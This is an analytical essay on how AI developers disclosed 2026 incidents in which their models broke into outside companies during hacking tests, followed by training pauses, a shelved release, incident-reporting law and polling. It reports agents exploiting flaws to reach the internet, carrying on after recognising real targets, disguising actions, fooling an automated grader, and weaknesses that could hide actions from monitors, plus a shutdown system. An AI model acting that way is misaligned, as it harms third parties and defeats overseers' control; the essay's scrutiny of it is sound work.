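This disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier, because OpenAI's victim had already gone public, while at least two of Anthropic's did not know they were victims. If Anthropic had never searched its records, the break-ins might have stayed hidden. But once it had found them, it would have been hard to keep them entirely secret, since it had to warn the organisations and its contractor. Going second also made the news less damaging, because Anthropic could compare its incidents with OpenAI's, and it used part of the post to explain why its own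 were less serious.

### Google answers a newspaper

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* says that Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but did not tell the public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Google confirmed the story on 18 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

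Google said the episode had not warranted disclosure because Gemini caused no damage and stopped each time it recognised that it had entered a real company's systems. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately".

If Google's description is accurate, stopping was the right behaviour, and better than what Opus 4.7 did in a very similar test. But the comparison with a bug bounty doesn't work, because companies that offer bounties invite people to look for flaws and set the rules in advance, and none of these three had invited Gemini. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it realised its target was real, and Anthropic published that case anyway. Google also declined to identify the version of Gemini, so outsiders can't connect the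 incident with a particular system card.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) observed that by September, Google was one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse. An outsider who took that silence as a good sign would have been wrong. Players in the laboratory disclosure game made a similar mistake when they guessed too high after the sender stayed silent.

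| Case | Who noticed first | When the company knew | When the company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The victim | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | Apparently its contractor | Late July | 18 September |

The third column gives the date each company connected its models with the break-ins. These dates make OpenAI's detection look better than it was, because the company had missed earlier warnings, and they don't show how long the other incidents went unnoticed. Anthropic found its oldest incident about three months after it happened.

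Meta disclosed a similar breach in a test that involved Irregular. OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Late notice is worse for a victim than for the public, because an organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion can't change its passwords or check what the intruder took. A government also has to consider the people whose records it holds.

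### Were these just badly configured tests?

Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues aims its developer does not want. The models had instructions to break into a target, and Anthropic had told them that nothing they could reach was real. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target was not proof that it was real. The models used basic methods and kept working on the assigned task. On this view, the solution is to disconnect the test machines from the internet and give clearer instructions.

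The best reply, drawn from Anthropic's own account, is that a misconfigured network explains how the models reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after it knew the company was real. The model eventually recognised this in all four of its runs and did not stop in any of them. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the malicious software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

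Anthropic found it encouraging that only the newest of the three models stopped, but rightly warned against reading much into this. The three models faced different situations, and even the newest had broken into a real system before it worked out where it was.

The argument about configuration is much weaker for OpenAI. Its agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, not through access that someone had left open. Some of them noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and then did it anyway. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part, so the test did not force the others to.

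OpenAI created conditions that encouraged the behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent and had removed safeguards that it uses in its products and says would have detected the attack. But customers also give agents impossible tasks without realising it. In early May, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to complete a spreadsheet could not open some linked files and tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access, although nobody had asked it to hack anything.

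OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI could have blamed the test instead, though it had weaker grounds for doing so than Anthropic.

Even an incident caused entirely by a wrong setting would be relevant to the debate about AI risk, because developers ask the public to trust them to study dangerous abilities safely. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the test machines were offline, and for about three months neither checked the records closely enough to find out that they weren't.

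### Why incident counts mislead

A reader might try to compare companies by counting the incidents that each has reported. That number depends on three things:

Reported incidents = incidents that occur × share detected × share disclosed

The figures in this example are invented.

| Firm | Incidents that occur | Share detected | Share of those disclosed | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
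| A | 10 | 90% | 100% | 9 |
| B | 30 | 30% | 30% | 2.7 |
| B, after adopting A's methods | 30 | 90% | 100% | 27 |

Firm B has three times as many incidents as firm A but reports about 3 while A reports about 9, so a reader who compares the reports will wrongly conclude that A has more. If B then starts to monitor its models properly and publish everything it finds, its reported total rises tenfold even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. Newspapers would probably describe this as a crisis at B. A manager who expects such coverage has a reason not to improve the monitoring.

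Something similar to the last row happened across the industry in the summer of 2026. The disclosures clustered between July and September, but Anthropic's oldest incident dated from April and Google's from May. Much of the apparent surge came from companies and their contractor searching for past incidents.

The companies also used different units. Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents, while about 700 OpenAI agents took part in what is usually called one incident. Comparing agents with runs would make OpenAI's total more than a hundred times Anthropic's, while comparing incidents makes it smaller. Neither comparison is fair, because the OpenAI agents were working together.

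Incidents that share a cause shouldn't count as independent evidence either. The break-ins by Claude and Gemini and the breach that Meta disclosed all involved Irregular's tests. If one contractor's mistake gave several developers' models access to the internet, the incidents reveal more about the industry's reliance on a single firm than about each developer. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern, though they did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

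Anthropic made its figures more useful by stating how many runs it had checked. Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't predict how often the same models would break into real systems elsewhere, but knowing the number of runs lets readers distinguish a company that searched thoroughly and found little from one that hardly searched. Google didn't give the number of runs checked for its three break-ins.

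There are probably many more incidents than the famous ones. METR documented dozens across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the companies' own investigations. A common log would be most useful if every company used the same definition of an incident and reported how much of its models' activity it had monitored.

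### What the law required

Developers did have legal duties to report some incidents, but most of these break-ins fit the rules badly. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
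- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

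Neither the companies nor their known victims reported injuries or damage on that scale, so only the last kind could apply. OpenAI's case is debatable. Its agents got around controls and experimented with disguising their actions, in a test of hacking rather than deception. But they were mostly trying to fool an automated grader, and their conduct may not have shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic and Google described no such deception. A developer's model could therefore break into three businesses without this law requiring the developer to tell the state.

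The deadline would also depend on the starting date. Fifteen days from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, was 4 August, but fifteen days from the alert on 27 June was 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If the law had applied to what OpenAI's staff saw in June, a report might have been due before Hugging Face knew it had a problem. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from public-records requests.

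New York's RAISE Act, which has a shorter deadline, does not take effect until January 2027. In Europe, companies that signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. This commitment is less clear for a research prototype that its developer never put on the market. The reports go to officials, not to the public.

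Older data breach laws mostly require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. Under European data protection law, for example, that organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who won't report the breach, but it works poorly when the intruder is a known company's model and the victim has noticed nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic reached could not have reported a breach before the end of July because they did not know about it.

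A better rule could require AI developers to notify the victim promptly whenever their model enters someone else's systems without permission, even if it does no damage, and to publish a short account once the victim has had time to make repairs. Google's explanation would not have excused its silence under such a rule. The drawback is that officials and readers would have to sort through many reports of trivial cases.

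### The official inquiries

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. At the end of the month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the breach, so the inquiry should not be treated as a result of the breach. The Medicare case led to a hearing in Australia.

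The break-ins came before several pauses in training, and according to Hindustan Times, they were the reason Amodei called on developers to slow down.

An official inquiry could answer questions that the company-approved investigation left out. The FTC and Senate committees can compel a company to hand over documents and can choose their own dates and questions, while METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's. They could ask why staff let the hacking test continue after the June alert, who at Google decided that three break-ins did not warrant disclosure, and how many incidents each company has logged but never published.

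## Paused training and shelved releases, July to December 2026

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their work. The press called most of these decisions pauses or delays, but what stopped varied greatly. Some affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Another affected pre-training, the earlier and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a vast amount of data. Others affected only what the public could buy.

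| Company and dates | What stopped, and for how long | Stated reason | What continued | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Hacking tests, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Claude's break-ins during tests, and a wider effort on alignment and security | Other work, including product releases | Anthropic, and its contractor for the tests they ran together |
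| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, until 28 August | Safety work after the attack on Hugging Face | Other research, and preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model had reached the internet during training | Products, and tests of new defences | OpenAI |
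| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, with no new date | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | Sales of earlier models | Anyone, for the missing release, but only OpenAI for the reason |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Stronger security and better alignment | Smaller-scale research, and sales | Anthropic |
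| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models, with no end date | Safeguards too weak to prevent misuse | Sales of existing models | Anyone, for missing releases, but only Anthropic for the reason |

Anthropic described its summer pauses in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and Axios reported OpenAI's August pause on the 18th. In both cases the company was the main source for what had stopped. Outsiders can see that a product has not been released, but they cannot tell whether a training run has started.

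The length of a pause is a poor measure of how much a company gave up. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days but covered both training and internal use of its best models. Anthropic's delay, which is almost four times as long, postpones one stage of work on one model.

### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI announced its second pause by 25 September, about five days after it began, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not tell the public until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For those 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought that training of its most capable models was still paused.

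OpenAI may have wanted to repair the flaws it had found before describing them. It could still have published the restart date without the technical details.

OpenAI explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved this work to offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs before resuming. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that are harder to exploit may remain.

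OpenAI also built a shutdown system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works. Every research task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before producing an answer. If staff or an automated monitor stop the task, Control Room rejects the next request, and the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it is working again.

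Outsiders can verify at least one result of this work. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers released new versions and a public record of the flaw. This supports OpenAI's claim to have tested its defences seriously, but it does not confirm when training stopped or restarted.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

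OpenAI later said that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is plausible, since the company lost training time and its staff couldn't use its best models for internal work. But by late September OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry, and another attack by its agents could have been ruinous, so a developer that cared only about its own survival would also have had good reason to stop for 11 days.

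### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with the pause still in force, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised.

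Suppose a user asks an agent to finish a report, but the agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. An agent that stays in scope tells the user, while one that doesn't might find a colleague's password and open the file anyway. The user can't object if the agent doesn't mention the password.

Several academics responded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, because he thought such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope" and "authorisation". He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not remove the underlying problem, and asked for evidence that any improvement extended beyond those tests. Anthropic found a similar problem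 when it trained a model on scenes resembling its blackmail test.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

The brakes comparison also helps to estimate what OpenAI gave up. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue the newer version would have brought in. If that version had raised sales by a hypothetical 5%, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month for every $1 billion of monthly revenue. That is a lot, but businesses are unlikely to want an agent that ignores their permissions, and a serious incident could have cost far more. Many careless companies would also have held this model back,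 at least after a summer like OpenAI's.

The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI is unusually careful, but better evidence that its tests and researchers can stop a product it had planned to release within weeks. The case for calling the decision a publicity stunt is also weaker than it was for GPT-2 or Claude Mythos Preview. The warnings about those models flattered their developers by describing the models as powerful, whereas OpenAI admitted that this one did not reliably follow instructions.

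Outsiders could confirm only that October passed without a release. They did not know the failure rate, the rate OpenAI would have accepted, whether the model was otherwise ready, or whether OpenAI's staff were still using it. The company's statement about restarting "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October did not name the models. A model that oversteps its authority may be more dangerous inside a developer than at a customer, because it could have access to the code and computers that produce the next model.

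### Two calls for limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slower pace before either of OpenAI's September decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), dated 12 September, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

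He had not supported the 2023 letter asking for a pause, because he thought nobody could have made good use of the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of deception would have taught researchers little. He argued that the models of 2026 offered plenty to learn from, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with close to an employee's level of access. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help where competition law got in the way, and asked governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic immediately committed to taking embedded evaluators, and OpenAI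 said it would match the commitment.

Amodei set out principles for a federal law in a second essay on 30 November. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Regulators could block models that passed a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

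OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold. They also complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether competitors followed similar standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that without shared standards, more cautious companies would be at "a competitive disadvantage".

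OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI promised to publish its figures over time, which could help outsiders see whether its progress had slowed. But OpenAI will calculate the figures itself. Perplexity also mostly reflects pre-training, while OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

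### Six weeks at Anthropic

Most people learned of Anthropic's delay from Amodei's second essay, but investors could have read about it five weeks earlier. On 26 October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic published a prospectus describing its business and risks to possible buyers. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, quotes the passage in which Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic listed the delay among its business risks because safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue.

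Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and added better alignment to the reasons for it. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

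Mathur wrote in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built computing clusters with very restricted access for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. It may reflect a thorough search, poor security to begin with, or both.

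Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. Meanwhile, its competitor Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

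Anthropic postponed the training run by six weeks but continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. Researchers can spend those weeks improving the methods they will use in the postponed run. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) put the delay into a model of AI progress and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. This estimate, which he thought was slightly low, implies that about 95% of the six weeks would be made up.

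Amodei and Lifland were measuring different effects of a delay. The cost to Anthropic depends on when its next model goes on sale and what competitors are selling by then, while the benefit to everyone else depends on when any developer's models gain dangerous capabilities. A delay can therefore be expensive for the company and still do little to slow the technology, although it may be worthwhile if the company uses the time to make the model harder to steal.

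Lifland thought more highly of a smaller announcement in the same essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He estimated that if this rule stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from one very uncertain forecasting model, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumed that the rule would apply to every small improvement.

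However, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. If staff use a new model to repair the software that runs all the company's experiments, they speed up both safety and capability research.

### What Anthropic gained

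Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. At a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, that added roughly $200 billion, far more than six weeks of work could plausibly have cost.

The delay does not account for all of this. Tech Trenches, though hostile to Anthropic, points out that a major stock index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Investors may also have liked other parts of the essay. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Still, investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

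A careless company would have wanted some of these gains too. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and any owner would want to protect them from theft. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He uses this story to explain how good practices spread, but it also suggests that Anthropic expects to make up part of what it gives up by being cautious.

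Outsiders could not confirm that Anthropic had planned to start pre-training in November, and they won't be able to see whether it starts in January. Ordinary problems, such as late chips or unfinished research, also delay training runs. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus before November began, so it did not invent the explanation after missing the date, but it might have foreseen an ordinary delay and described it as caution.

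The postponed run is therefore modest evidence of caution. The decision to withhold Mythos is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had a finished model that customers wanted to buy. Amodei later estimated on X that holding it back from February to June had lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The hold on new releases could become stronger evidence than the training delay because it costs Anthropic sales and the public can see how long it lasts. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models, while Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* described the company as postponing some launches. The amount of lost sales depends on how many finished models Anthropic is holding and how good they are, which only the company knows.

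### Publicity, capture and selective pausing

Critics accused Anthropic of pausing only what nobody would miss. Tech Trenches wrote, "What sells this quarter arrived on schedule." The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

This is a fair description of the training delay. The best defence is that selling a model that has passed its tests and training a more capable one carry different risks, so a sensible company might postpone the training and continue the sales. But this works only if outsiders trust the tests. It also does not explain why, if safeguards against misuse were too weak for new models on 30 November, they were good enough for the ones released three weeks earlier.

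Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious, because Amodei's warnings repeatedly appeared close to product launches and fundraising. It names four such events that autumn: the launches of 22 September and 9 November, the prospectus of 26 October and the listing of 19 November. But 70 of the 91 days from 1 September to 30 November fall within 11 days of at least one of them, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had about a 77% chance of looking just as suspicious. When a company launches products and raises money this often, almost any warning it publishes can look like advertising.

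A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to benefit itself and burden its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere in their concern. But sincere people can also propose rules that favour them. Amodei's law would exempt small companies, but a newcomer approaching the frontier would have to pay for tests, evaluators and waiting periods with much less money than Anthropic raised from its listing.

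According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and mostly distrust the industry. A leak in October weakened this reply. Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on reporting incidents and disclosing risks.

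Six weeks later, Amodei called for a federal law that would let regulators block internal training and would leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind after criticism, since one of its policy staff had promised within days of the leak to revise the part about state laws. Or the draft may have been the most that Anthropic thought Congress would pass. The next bill the company supports will be better evidence of its position than either document.

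Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but did not address how to control officials with the power to shut it down. People who worry more about AI than Amodei does were also dissatisfied. Lifland wanted AI research to stop as soon as possible while the United States sought a deal with China. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei gives no reason for his claim that developers can build AI safely and would notice if they couldn't.

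Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the more companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes, and that governments should set enforceable limits.

### Employees who asked for a slower pace

Some of the companies' staff had raised the idea in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", before the chief executives did. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. Amodei adopted the letter's phrase for his September essay.

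Because the letter asks for preparation, employees could sign it whether they expected a catastrophe next year or merely thought a plan would be useful. The signatures therefore show little about how close the signatories think the danger is. Signing also became safer once their own chief executives had endorsed the idea. The letter is better evidence that concern about speed was respectable inside the companies than that it was correct.

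Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in the week before Amodei's September essay. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Outsiders don't know how many shares he gave up, but Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion within three months. Like Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares in 2024, he very probably believed what he said.

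Coxon had also seen both companies from the inside, as few critics have. But his main accusation concerned a strategy that the companies largely acknowledge. Outsiders can learn from his resignation how alarming a well-informed person found that strategy, but much less about whether a particular safeguard worked or a particular pause took place.

### How outsiders could check a pause

An embedded evaluator could check most of the dates. Confirming Anthropic's delay, for example, would require a plan from before the autumn that scheduled pre-training for November, and records of what the computing clusters ran instead. Checking the 14-day rule would require a log of every job that used the new model. Judging whether security had improved enough to justify restarting would be much harder.

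Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's work at the company between 12 August and 29 October gives some idea of what such evaluators can learn. Its researchers studied internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought the company's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. No outsider could have estimated this from product launches. An evaluator who repeated the measurement could show whether a promised slowdown had happened.

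The arrangement has limits beyond the redactions in METR's review. thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators an employee's full access, largely to protect trade secrets. Amodei's model for the idea is banking, where government supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. But embedded evaluators lack the legal powers of bank supervisors, so a developer that dislikes their questions can stop inviting them. Amodei wants the law to change this.

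Companies could also publish more about the models they use internally, as Charnock and colleagues have urged. A short public entry for each model would do much to inform outsiders about a pause. It would give the dates when training began and ended, the date when staff first used the model, and whether the model had been used to develop its successors. Outsiders would have known from such a record by early October that OpenAI's training had resumed, and would know whether GPT-6.1 Astra was still in use inside the company. Dates reveal something to competitors, but less than computing budgets do. The summaries that the California and New York laws require are confidential, so they won't help the public.

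Investors can sometimes punish a company for lying, which evaluators and public records would not do. Under American securities law, people who bought shares in Anthropic's offering can sue over a false statement in the prospectus if it was important and they lost money, and they don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. For later statements, such as Amodei's essay, they would generally have to prove intent or recklessness. This legal risk is a good reason to trust the prospectus more than an ordinary blog post. Because of that risk, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something.

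But securities law is designed to protect shareholders from losses rather than to protect the public from AI. Suppose Anthropic had secretly started pre-training in November. If investors found out, they might be pleased that the next model was arriving sooner, and the share price might rise. Shareholders would then have no loss to sue over, although regulators could still act. Investor lawsuits are therefore better suited to catching a company that hides a danger to its business than one that exaggerates its caution. A company can also protect itself with vague wording, and securities law requires it only to describe its safeguards truthfully, not to keep them.

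California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. To enforce the ban, the state would first have to find out that a statement was false.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies much more on goodwill. President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei thinks it supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. An auditor with good access might detect a false claim about a pause, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored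 it would risk only embarrassment if somebody found out.

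## What the public concluded, 2023 to 2026

Embarrassment restrains a company only if people notice what it did and think less of it. By the autumn of 2026, about three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and more Americans expected harm from AI than expected good. It is much harder to show that anything a company did changed their minds. Most of the detailed polling comes from the United States, so it may not describe opinion elsewhere.

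### How news can move the public

News can change what people think about an issue, or only how important they think it is. Political scientists call the second effect agenda-setting. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. Their answers closely matched what the news covered most, but editors may have been covering what people already cared about. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues later tested whether coverage itself changes people's priorities by showing volunteers edited television news for a week. Those who saw extra stories about weak American defences came to rate defence as a more important problem.

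A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, argued in *After Disaster* (1997) that such events matter largely because people who already wanted change can use them. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow. But it hurt few people outside the companies, and the public learned what had happened in instalments over six weeks. It prompted a Senate inquiry, so it may have drawn more attention from officials than from the public. Withholding a model or postponing a training run does no visible harm, so any effect on opinion must come mostly through news coverage.

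AI had not yet become an ordinary party issue by May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Ipsos (2026) asked 1,271 American adults which party had the better approach to each of 13 issues. On AI, 54% said they didn't know, while no more than 31% said so on any other issue. This may reflect how little people had thought about AI, or how little the parties had said about it. Ipsos also asked people to choose the country's most important problem from a list, but the list did not include AI, so we can't tell how many would have chosen it.

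### What would show that a company changed minds

The simplest way to test whether a company's decision changed public opinion is to ask the same question shortly before and after it. The wording, the answer options and the method of choosing respondents have to stay the same, because changing any of them can shift the result more than the decision did.

A change in opinion after an event can have a different cause, even when the before-and-after comparison is perfect. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction in September 2026, days before the company's chief executive called for a slower pace. Companies were also announcing job cuts that they linked to AI, and people were fighting plans to build data centres near their homes. A poll that found more pessimism that month could not show how much each of these contributed.

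Pollsters who return to the same people can see who changed their mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a panel survey, run from 16 June to 19 July, that repeated questions from the spring. The survey ended two days before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it could serve as a baseline for measuring the public's reaction to that news. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) could provide a baseline for Anthropic's November delay, because Epoch AI and Ipsos asked 2,015 adults on 9–11 October how they felt about AI.

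A randomised experiment is better at separating a story's effect from other causes. Researchers randomly assign people to read either a story about a company's decision or a different story. If the two groups then give different answers, the story is the likely reason. But the experiment measures the effect of reading the story, and most people may never come across it in ordinary life.

### A rise of three points

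In March 2026, Reuters and Ipsos began asking Americans whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% answered "negative" in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the polling began. Only 11% answered "positive", and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

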